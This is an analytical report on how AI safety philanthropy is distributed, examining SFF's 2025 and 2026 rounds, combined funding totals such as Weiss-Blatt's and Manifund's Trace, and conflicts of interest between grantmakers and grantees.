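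Insiders therefore probably got most of the money that went to these ten recipients, though this isn't proven. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for the whole round, because about 58% of the AI money went to smaller recipients, from university laboratories to individual LessWrong writers. If a coder left all of those unclassified, the bounds on insiders' share of the round's AI money would be 20% and 100%.

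### Matching pledges

In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, which match the outside money each recipient raises by a deadline. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the round, or 28%, and the other $24.62 million was recommended unconditionally.

The recipient chooses the rate at which Tallinn will match donations. Lightcone chose 25 cents per dollar donated, so it had to raise $2 million to collect its full $500,000. MIRI chose dollar for dollar and had to raise $1.39 million by the end of 2025. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three dollars per dollar and needed only $90,000 to collect $270,000. Applicants who agreed to accept a matching pledge got a boost in the software's calculations, because the pledge could bring in outside money. A $1 million pledge therefore doesn't mean recommenders would have supported a $1 million grant.

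Pledges made up 43% of the money recommended to the ten largest AI recipients but only 16% of the money recommended to the rest. At least 87% of MIRI's money was conditional, and the share was even higher for PIBBSS.

Leaving out the pledges reduces the lower bound from 48% to 40%, because the ten recipients' total falls from $12.24 million to $6.98 million and the clear insiders' part falls from $5.87 million to $2.76 million. These figures exclude the pledges that SFF lists by recipient, which total $8.83 million. The table doesn't assign a further $0.88 million to any recipient. This was conditional money that SFF had first awarded as speculation grants.

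The last deadline was in September 2026, so each pledge has now either been paid or lapsed, but the 2025 table doesn't record which. Until SFF publishes the payments, it is best to report the share both with and without pledges.

Speculation grants create a smaller discrepancy in the other direction. Seven recipients had already been awarded more than the recommenders later supported, and SFF let them keep the larger amount. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, kept a speculation grant of $235,000, although the recommenders later supported only $85,000. These differences add $0.59 million, which is why SFF gives both $34.33 million and $34.92 million as totals for the same round.

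### Three groups of recommenders

SFF divided its 2025 recommenders into three tracks. The Main Track had six recommenders. The Freedom Track, which concerns concentrations of power and threats to liberty, had three, as did the Fairness Track, which concerns people whom AI might leave behind. Because recommenders on every track could evaluate every eligible application, comparing the tracks shows roughly how different people would divide money among the same applicants.

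The table below compares the money that went to the three community bodies in the round (CEA, MIRI and Lightcone) with the money that went to four university groups: Cornell's Responsible AI Lab, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, a Toronto language-processing group and a collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

| Recommenders | Total | To the three community bodies | To the four university groups |
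|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | 9.4% | 0.3% |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | 11.3% | 0.3% |
| Fairness Track | $1.80 million | 0% | 27% |
| Simulated average | $3.58 million | 1.1% | 4.0% |

The Fairness Track recommenders had different priorities from the other tracks. They gave $170,000 to the Cornell laboratory, which got nothing from any other track, and nothing to MIRI or Lightcone. But they also supported organizations with community ties. Their largest recommendation, $318,000, was for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and they gave FAR.AI the same amount as Cornell. These organizations may do good work by almost anyone's standards, or they may have been the best-known applicants in AI governance and safety research after speculation grants had narrowed the field.

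The choice of recommenders matters less if the donor gives some of them very little money to direct. SFF had expected each specialized track to direct between $2 million and $4 million. Tallinn's curves and final adjustments led to $13.99 million for the Freedom Track and $1.80 million for the Fairness Track, or about $4.7 million and $0.6 million per recommender. If the three tracks had directed equal amounts and each had divided its money in the same proportions as it actually did, the university groups would have received about 9% of that money, compared with their actual 2.1% of the round. Their share would probably have been a little lower than 9%, because each extra dollar is worth less as a group gets more.

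MIRI got $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, but two of the Main Track's recommenders lead MIRI, so the low figure may not reflect what the track's recommenders thought of it. Readers also can't tell from a track's total whether all of its recommenders supported a project or only one did.

Other rounds could show whether the pattern holds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six recommenders, and three of them returned in 2025: Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson on the Freedom Track, and Irene Solaiman on the Fairness Track. None of the three it names for the Main Track is named for 2025. If the Main Track's choices changed much more between the two years than the other tracks' did, that would suggest that individual recommenders strongly affect who gets funded.

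### The 2026 round and comparisons over time

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $63.64 million in its 2026 main round, 85% more than in its 2025 round. SFF had planned to distribute between $14 million and $28 million across the same three tracks.

The 2025 insider share should not be applied to the larger total, because a bigger budget would have gone to a different mix of recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the recommenders' curves to estimate where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. MIRI received 4.7% of the actual round but would have received only $160,000, or about 1%, of the extra $15 million. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $1.21 million, more than twice its actual recommendation. The International Association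 for Safe and Ethical AI got nothing in the round but would have received $510,000. The mix would have changed because recommenders thought some of the best-funded organizations had nearly enough money.

More organizations also applied, submitting about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications as a recommender in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the round could fully support. This is one recommender's judgment, but it suggests that a shortage of good applicants explains less of the insider share now than it did in SFF's early rounds.

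Recommenders in 2026 had little time for each proposal. SFF asked them to skim all 200 or so and form opinions on at least 50, and told them to expect 30 hours of work. That leaves at most 36 minutes on average for each of the 50. *SFF is very suboptimal* says the work took much longer than 30 hours, and its author doesn't remember reading a single application in full. Recommenders often used AI summaries instead. The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp. disputed several of the post's other complaints and pointed out that recommenders could divide the detailed evaluations among themselves. Still, a recommender with half an hour for a proposal will probably rely on what they already know about the applicant, which would favour people in their own circle.

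SFF's share also depends on what other funders do. According to the post, Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organizations it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund. The year after Good Ventures withdrew from some rationalist work, SFF recommended $2.9 million for MIRI and Lightcone, some of it conditional. If SFF is partly filling that gap, its insider share will look high because Coefficient Giving's looks lower, and neither share alone would measure the money available to insiders.

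Tallinn gave all the money in the 2025 table. To compare his giving in 2025 and 2026, a coder would first have to separate out Moskovitz's contribution to the 2026 round.

SFF planned three additional rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each. It described them as a way to reach projects that might not have found support in earlier rounds. Counting these rounds in SFF's total giving would lower the insider share of that total without changing who receives its AI safety money.

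Comparisons with earlier years have a similar problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives $21 million for the first round of 2023 and $21.29 million for the second. Together these exceed the 2025 total, but the second figure includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that used the same software. SFF puts the round's recommendations at $9.16 million without Lightspeed. Adding Lightspeed's own list to SFF's announced totals would count the $9.62 million twice.

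## Totals that combine many funders

Most public arguments about AI safety money use one large total instead of the three funders' separate records. The best-known total comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn of AI catastrophe and is critical of them. In December 2023, she estimated that effective altruism had put about $500 million into work on "existential risk" from AI, the danger that it will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. By October 2026, her total was $2.879 billion, of which she attributed about $2.034 billion (71%) to Coefficient Giving.

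### How the total grew

Comparing the first figure with the latest one exaggerates the growth in giving. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that the data behind the $500 million figure and another of $883 million left out $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it raises those totals to $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion. With FLI's money in the 2023 figure too, the total grew about 2.5-fold by October 2026 instead of nearly sixfold.

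The $665 million was a cryptocurrency gift that FLI received in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum. The figure therefore measures how much money FLI had, which could be very different from how much FLI spent on AI.

Other sources make the early estimate of $500 million look reasonable. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to the field by 2023. All other donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, would then have given about $170 million.

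The $2.034 billion for Coefficient Giving is harder to match to money already spent. Adding the funder's own figures for 2024 and 2025 to the $330 million gives $849 million, which leaves nearly $1.2 billion unexplained. Grants from late 2023 and from categories that those figures exclude would fill part of this gap, but most of the gap probably comes from the much larger commitments of 2026. Grantees may not have received much of that money by October.

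### Which amounts can be added

Weiss-Blatt's 2026 total combines past grants, transfers to affiliated organizations, recommendations and projected commitments. Past grants are the safest of these to add up, as long as the researcher removes regrants between the listed funders.

Transfers to affiliates don't belong in the sum. Suppose a donor gives a charity $100 million, the charity moves it all to a sister foundation, and the foundation grants $20 million to researchers. Adding the three amounts gives $220 million, but the researchers have received only $20 million, and the other $80 million is still in the foundation's account.

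Recommendations, including SFF's matching pledges, can count once a donor has paid them, provided the donor's own list doesn't include the same gift.

Projected commitments should have a separate total. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projected that SFF would give $30 million in 2026, but SFF's main round alone came to more than twice that. The total on Longview Philanthropy's website rose by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June 2026, and the bulletin doubled that increase to estimate about $350 million for the year. This is a sensible guess for someone planning a fundraising campaign, but it doesn't belong in a total of grants that recipients have already spent.

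Even a single funder's commitments can be hard to reconcile with its yearly giving. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, about half of Coefficient Giving's $2 billion for 2026 will go to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. If AI gets the other half, nothing is left for farm animals, scientific research or biosecurity. The most likely explanations are that the figures are rounded and that Coefficient Giving will pay its AI commitments over several years.

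Weiss-Blatt dealt with some of these problems herself by leaving out another $868.4 million that was uncertain or overlapped with money she had already counted. Including it would have raised her total by 30%, to about $3.75 billion. A more cautious version would count only paid grants and confirmed recommendations, and would assign each dollar to one final recipient.

### Why the total gives no insider share

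Even a perfect version of this total would measure how much community funders spent on existential risk, not how much money went to insiders. That spending is closer to the denominator of the insider share than to the share itself.

Suppose one funder gives $100 million to its staff's former colleagues, and another gives the same amount to strangers who answered an advertisement. Each adds $100 million to Weiss-Blatt's total, even though the first funder's insider share is 100% and the second's is zero.

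Her map can't separate the two cases because it has no category for outsiders. Roytburg (2025) writes in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that the map covers hundreds of organizations, from university laboratories to blogs. Counting them all as insiders would make the share 100% by definition, which is the same circularity as in the funding test.

Calling Coefficient Giving a community funder is reasonable. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that it still funds much of the effective-altruist movement's infrastructure, although he also said that the label has "a lot of baggage" and that many staff come from outside the movement. This doesn't establish whether a particular grantee belongs to the community.

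The total is better evidence of concentration among donors. Coefficient Giving supplied 71% of the money in Weiss-Blatt's figures, and 72% of the about $554 million that the bulletin estimates all its listed funders gave in 2025. The two counts cover different periods and somewhat different donors, so their agreement is partly luck. Both still support Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the field depends heavily on a few rich people.

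### The money in political arguments

Journalists were covering the grants' role in politics before Weiss-Blatt published her first total. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows, about 0.1% of Weiss-Blatt's latest total. A critic worried about influence in Congress could fairly say that dollar totals understate the problem, since paying a few well-placed staff may matter more than a large research grant.

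Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because fellows could help write laws on subjects in which their backers had a stake. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document stating that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that candidates needn't share any particular worldview. The document makes Zwetsloot's denial somewhat less convincing for the first group of fellows, though it doesn't show whom the programme turned down.

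Other critics in the article objected mainly to the subject of the work. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Open Philanthropy answered that many of its AI policy grantees don't particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Measuring the share of money that goes to insiders can't answer Raji's objection, which would stand even if every grantee were an outsider. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* also found deep concern about billionaires' influence in Washington, and some agreement that longer-term risks belong in the debate.

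David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made much stronger claims in November 2025. Citing Weiss-Blatt's research, he said a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

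The poll can't show that philanthropy changed American opinion, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect opinions of AI. Showing that would require more specific evidence, such as a comparison of similar people who had and hadn't seen the campaigns. The $1 billion also includes technical research and training, which few members of the public encounter.

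A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, and that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson addressed the funder's motives and didn't dispute the amount of money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a more direct answer. He said that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about other dangers. If that is right, the supposed propaganda has mostly failed to spread its message. Adelstein cited no survey in the article, but a survey could test his argument.

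Adelstein also argued, correctly, that the fact that rich people consider a risk serious is no evidence against it. This is a good reason not to dismiss AI risk because of who pays for the research, but it doesn't rebut the narrower charge that the same people keep getting the grants.

Wang (2026) looked at people instead of totals in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Wang investigated *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow the development of automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support, and Wang tried to connect both to effective altruism.

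The evidence varies greatly in quality. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at EA Global in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy. That would easily satisfy the founder test if Hedley counts as a founder. The evidence linking Steven Adler, who founded Guidelight, to effective altruism is much weaker. Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder is an effective altruist according to Wang, and donated to a political committee funded mostly by a group that gets much of its money from Anthropic. Someone with no interest in effective altruism could easily have done both. Wang's evidence for Encode is its funders, including SFF, which amounts to the funding test.

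Wang concluded that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win support for a slowdown. Readers of the letter have good reason to want to know Hedley's history. But ties between organizers don't show that they planned the events the letter responded to, or that 1,300 employees signed it for any reason other than agreeing with it.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a still larger figure of $5.9 billion for spending by a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving, with another $37.8 billion pledged, according to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Smith puts Coefficient Giving's total giving at $7 billion, including grants for global health and animal welfare, so the $5.9 billion can't be a count of AI safety grants unless nearly every other estimate is far too low. *The Proxy Battle* also criticizes the Post for favourably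 quoting the head of Build American AI without explaining who funds the group. Build American AI's parent, Leading the Future, has received money from an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the opposing side.

### Manifund's Trace database

Trace, a database that Manifund launched in 2026, is now the best public starting point for a combined count. *Announcing Trace* reports that the database covers $2.8 billion in AI safety funding going back to 2003, made up of over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients.

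That total is within 3% of Weiss-Blatt's, but Manifund's *Trace* includes funders outside effective altruism, such as Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its data also end slightly earlier. Manifund last updated most of its sources in late August 2026, before SFF announced its 2026 round and before many of Coefficient Giving's summer grants could have appeared on the funder's website.

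Trace can't produce an insider share yet because it has no information about founders or staff. Manifund would like to add descriptions of organizations and their teams. Until then, a researcher could download Manifund's spreadsheet of the grants and add a column for the founder test.

The data would need cleaning first. AI does most of the sorting by cause and can make mistakes. Where funders don't report their donations, Manifund enters its own estimates of their totals, which have no recipients to classify. Trace also uses overlapping sources, such as SFF's and Tallinn's lists of donations, or funders' lists and recipients' own announcements, so the data would need to be checked for gifts entered twice.

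Classifying 1,800 recipients at 20 minutes each would take 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. It would be faster to classify all the largest recipients and a random sample of the rest. With a sample of 200, the estimated percentage of insiders among the smaller recipients would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points at most, not counting uncertainty from disputed cases.

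Trace has a large advantage over Weiss-Blatt's map for this purpose because it includes funders with few roots in the community. A researcher could apply the same test to their grantees and to Coefficient Giving's. Schmidt Sciences would be a useful comparison, but it focuses on academic research, so it would probably give a smaller share of its money to insiders than Coefficient Giving does even if both funders ignored personal ties.

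### Donors outside the three records

A study that covered only Coefficient Giving, LTFF and SFF would leave out much more money in 2026 than in 2025. The table below uses the bulletin's estimates, some of which overlap.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| LTFF | $3 million | No estimate |
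| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Three smaller funders | $16 million | $10 million |

The three funders' records cover about 79% of the money for 2025 but 58% of that expected for 2026. Replacing the SFF estimate with the actual size of its main round changes the 2026 figure by less than one percentage point. Most of the drop in coverage comes from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

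The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give at least $1 billion this year across all its causes. The bulletin's $250 million is an estimate of how much of that will go to AI safety, based partly on the $130 million in grants the foundation had already announced.

Much of the foundation's other giving concerns AI but not AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism, so that they can explore how AI might help them. Hardly any of these groups are likely to be insiders. If a coder added that $50 million to $250 million of AI safety grants, the foundation's insider share would fall by about a sixth, even though its safety grants were the same.

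Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually be far larger. The company's stock market debut in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

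None of this belongs in a count of AI safety grants yet. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of these promises depends on Anthropic's share price, as does the company's plan to match employees' gifts by up to three to one. If the price halves, the founders' pledge will be worth $56 billion. The donors also haven't said how they will divide the money among causes, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of it.

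Older donors face some of the same risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI. An AI crash could therefore reduce the money in all the records at once, including those of funders with no formal connection to an AI company.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of another grants database, predicts that Coefficient Giving, Longview and SFF will absorb much of the new donors' money. It describes them as especially well suited to repeat grantees and "opportunities already in their networks". If this is right, the new money could go to many of the same organizations as the old.

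Outsiders may find it hard to trace donations from Anthropic employees. Money that employees give through Coefficient Giving may appear in its public list, but many donors use donor-advised funds. The charities that run those funds report which organizations received grants, but they don't have to name the donor who recommended each one. A researcher could still classify the recipients, but couldn't tell which ones received money from people at Anthropic.

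## Links between those who decide grants and those who receive them

An insider share counts grant money that went to members of the effective-altruist or rationalist community, whether or not the people who approved it knew them. A direct tie is a family, romantic, financial, working or close personal relationship between someone who helped decide a grant and someone at the organization that received it. Two people can have a direct tie, for example as housemates, even if neither is interested in effective altruism or rationalism.

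Direct ties between grantmakers and grantees are closer to the strong form of the charge than shared affiliation is. Most are also easier to verify, because jobs, board seats and marriages have dates, while a coder must set a threshold before calling someone an effective altruist. Friendships are the main exception.

### The careers of grant staff

In June 2025, Jason Green-Lowe published a census of the AI safety grant staff at five funders: Open Philanthropy, LTFF, SFF, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures. He searched their LinkedIn profiles and official biographies for experience in philanthropy outside effective altruism, and found six people who had some. One had spent a decade as a chief development officer, a job that mostly involves raising money. Three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at mainstream nonprofits, and two had briefly held jobs that seemed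 unrelated to grants. As far as he could tell, none of the staff had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

Green-Lowe argued that these staff had mostly learned grantmaking from one another, and that warm relations with some researchers could subtly bias them. He wanted funders to score applications against written criteria, as he had done for five years while helping about 30 counties award grants for homelessness services. An evaluator who wanted to help a friend would then have to lie about whether the application met a criterion.

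Green-Lowe also ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress on AI safety. All five funders had turned down CAIP's requests for money, and it could no longer pay any staff. Open Philanthropy mentioned doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes" and lobbying record when it refused. Green-Lowe's personal stake doesn't make the careers he described less real, but it is a reason to check how he drew the boundaries.

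The census leaves out staff who work on other causes, such as Carl Robichaud of Longview, who previously ran nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade. LinkedIn profiles can omit jobs, and SFF is a poor fit for a staff census because its recommenders change every round. Most importantly, the census covers only the people who make grants, not those who receive them. Someone from a mainstream foundation can still have friends among the applicants, so a shared career path is evidence of a small circle but not of a tie to any particular grantee.

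Green-Lowe sent the funders a draft a week before publication. Several people offered corrections, but he wrote that none changed his main point. An LTFF manager had told him that LTFF "of course" had no formalized criteria, since no functional fund in the world does, and that it deliberately chose managers with different principles. Green-Lowe answered with scoring rubrics from other foundations. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would chase any published target, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. These replies concern his proposed remedy more than his census. One reader who welcomed the post thought the problem was that effective altruists prefer to stay politically neutral, which would hurt a lobbying group no matter whom it knew.

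### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

The best-documented direct tie is between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and would join OpenAI's board as part of the grant.

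The ties may have affected the evaluation. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organizations that best fitted what it was looking for. It also consulted technical advisers about this grant but didn't publish their names, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei and Christiano helped to assess their own employer.

Open Philanthropy also had reasons that didn't depend on anyone's friendships. It thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then matter far more than groups working only on risk. OpenAI did become very important, as Open Philanthropy had predicted. OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership. It counted the existing relationships as an advantage because they would make communication easier, and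 nobody can know whether it would have made the same offer without them.

OpenAI was only "disputed" under the founder test, so a count of grants to insiders could miss this grant, while a count of direct ties would have to include it.

Under Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy, investigators must list the family members, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might come up in their grantmaking, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides which conflicts are material and what to do about them. The investigator may only have to tell the other approvers about the conflict, or may need an independent reviewer or have to withdraw. The choice depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. In a field with few specialists, an investigator with a strong tie could therefore keep working on the grant.

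Open Philanthropy argued that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best chances to do good. That is plausible for a young field, but readers haven't been able to check this since 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most of these connections. Its published policy requires staff to report any gift worth more than $50 that they can't refuse, but readers can't find out how many investigators have withdrawn from a grant. Coefficient Giving has kept much of the policy's wording.

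### Oliver Habryka's roles

Habryka was an LTFF manager while running Lightcone, which received money from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Holding both jobs created a direct tie when LTFF paid an organization that employed him, and also when another funder asked him to evaluate applications in a round that included Lightcone's. It doesn't create one in every LTFF grant.

In April 2019, Habryka recommended an LTFF grant to CFAR. CFAR was providing LessWrong with operational support at the time, which technically made him a CFAR employee. He disclosed this in an edit to the write-up, adding that LessWrong raised its own money and did its own hiring. He felt free to criticize CFAR, and did, but was slightly more reluctant to speak harshly of individuals who worked one floor away from him.

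In 2021, Habryka was a recommender in an SFF round that allocated $9.6 million, some of it to Lightcone, which was then part of CFAR. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that LTFF had received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF. Tallinn was therefore supporting both Lightcone, Habryka's own organization, and a fund Habryka helped to manage, while also relying on Habryka's advice.

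Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) quotes Habryka as saying he helped distribute more than $150 million through SFF, LTFF, the ARM Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Donors may reasonably value that experience, but an applicant he rates poorly could face the same opinion at several funders that look independent.

LTFF's managers did try to write rules for such cases. Habryka's *Request for Feedback* (2020) set out a draft policy with unusually exact thresholds:

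| Manager's relationship with the applicant | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Partner now or within the past year, or close family | Withdraw from the decision |
| Housemate, or a substantial romance that ended more than a year ago | Disclose publicly if the manager stays on the grant |
| Close friend, at about four hours together a month | Disclose |
| Shared project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work | Disclose |
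| Ordinary friend | No requirement |

A separate draft policy from CEA barred managers from proposing grants to any organization that employed them or had employed them in the previous 12 months. If CFAR counted as Habryka's employer, this rule would have stopped him from proposing the 2019 grant.

Habryka opposed having managers recuse themselves more often over conflicts of interest. He wrote that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and that the whole team could spend at most an hour on each grant. If those managers withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take their colleagues' word for it, which would make the decision less accountable. He preferred to keep the conflicted manager's vote and collect more outside references.

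Several readers disagreed. One thought any close friendship should require recusal. Another pointed out that a recused manager could still supply information while the others voted. A third argued that Open Philanthropy could justify more secrecy because it mainly advised a few rich people with private access to its reasoning, whereas LTFF's donors depended on what the fund published. Habryka's argument is convincing for an obscure research project that only one manager can follow, but much weaker for an organization as well known as CFAR, which other people could have evaluated.

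A later working version of the policy made recusal the default for close friends, close colleagues and housemates as well as partners. The fund could make an exception if nobody else could evaluate the application well. The wider recusal rule probably made decisions fairer. But managers no longer had to mention conflicts or recusals in public reports, which made the decisions harder to check.

The same questions now apply to Lightcone's own funding platform. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) lists about $2 million from LTFF for the first round. Lightcone agreed to waive its normal 5% fee on that money, which would have been about $100,000. Habryka chooses the evaluators unless a funder brings in its own. His first group included himself, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and Caleb Parikh, the head of LTFF. The announcement does not restrict which organizations evaluators may recommend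 and contains no rule about conflicts of interest.

Evaluators on Lightcone's platform normally earn 2% of the money they direct. One of them, Mowshowitz, has served four times as an SFF recommender. If he evaluates Lightcone for SFF again, he may have a financial tie to its platform that he didn't have in 2025. Funders on the platform have some protection because, by default, they can see each evaluator's priorities before deciding whom to trust, but the public can't see them.

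### MIRI's leaders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Two of SFF's six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI. Only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.607 million from SFF that year came from the Main Track, and the rest from the Freedom Track.

That is roughly what one would expect if Bourgon and Soares had stayed out of the decision. According to Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on how to treat them. A conflicted recommender could answer questions about an applicant but couldn't join the discussion or direct money to it. He thought the ban mattered less than people might expect, because another enthusiastic recommender often made up for the missing money.

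It is unclear whether the same rule applied in 2025, since Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of that round doesn't include one. Recusal also can't fully explain the $46,000, because the other four Main Track recommenders were presumably free to support MIRI. They may not have rated it highly, or they may have expected the Freedom Track to fund it. The simulated recommender, which averaged everyone's curves, allocated nothing to MIRI. If Bourgon and Soares entered zeros, that average would have been only a sixth lower than the average of the other ten. Most likely, one or more people on the Freedom Track were very keen on MIRI and most of the others weren't.

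Recusal doesn't rule out influence, because recommenders adjust their curves after talking to one another, and SFF doesn't restrict what they discuss with each other or with Tallinn outside the process. Bourgon and Soares could have influenced MIRI's award without directing any money to it, although there is no evidence that they did.

A less obvious tie involves the Eisenstat Research Program, which received half of its money through MIRI. The Main Track recommended $251,000 for the programme, more than five times what it recommended for MIRI. The programme also had support from the Freedom Track and the simulated average, so MIRI's leaders were not its only supporters. But SFF hasn't said publicly whether a recommender must withdraw when their organization only handles an applicant's money.

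One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) three Freedom Track recommenders in 2025 was anonymous, so outsiders cannot check that person's ties to MIRI. The year before, SFF named only six of twelve recommenders. SFF allows recommenders to publish their own curves if they protect other people's anonymity and applicants' privacy, so Bourgon and Soares could show whether they assigned any value to MIRI or to the Eisenstat programme. SFF could also mark recusals in its table, where it already uses asterisks for grants a recommender has publicly disowned.

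### Ties that keep money away

A direct tie to a grantmaker can also cost an organization funding. According to Habryka, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and the AI evaluator METR have avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. He thought both could have received funding otherwise. In ARC's case, he pointed to a conflict of interest between Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. He later acknowledged that ARC seemed to have received some Open Philanthropy money in 2022, which suggests that the conflict didn't rule out funding entirely.

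Habryka also said that when ARC and METR turned to other donors to avoid a conflict of interest at Open Philanthropy, they took up a very large part of the money that Open Philanthropy didn't control. He said this left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Green-Lowe's own organization, CAIP, is another example. One of LTFF's managers had worked at CAIP until February 2024, and LTFF rejected CAIP's application the next month. Green-Lowe repeatedly asked this former colleague why CAIP wasn't a priority. The manager replied that political advocacy seemed unpromising in general and that CAIP's results were disappointing. It isn't known whether the manager took part in the decision. Someone who has worked inside an organization also knows its weaknesses, so a coder can't assume that every tie helped the applicant.

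### A count of direct ties

No funder publishes a count of direct ties, but the method would be simple. For each grant, a coder would list everyone who took part in the decision and everyone who leads the recipient, then check each pair for a tie on the date of the grant. The draft LTFF thresholds would make a good starting point. The coder would also record whether the person with the tie withdrew. Then:

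direct-tie share = money from grants in which a tied person took part / all money

Grants where a decision-maker with a conflict of interest stepped aside should be reported as a separate total, so that a funder that handles its conflicts well doesn't look the same as one that ignores them.

SFF's 2025 round shows how much the definitions matter. The table applies four rules to the ties of Bourgon and Soares alone. Its percentages are new calculations based on the round's total of $34.33 million.

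| Money counted as tied | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| All of MIRI's recommendation | $1,607,000 | 4.7% |
| The same, plus MIRI's half of the Eisenstat money | $1,903,500 | 5.5% |
| Only the Main Track's money for MIRI | $46,000 | 0.1% |
| The same, plus half of the Main Track's Eisenstat money | $171,500 | 0.5% |

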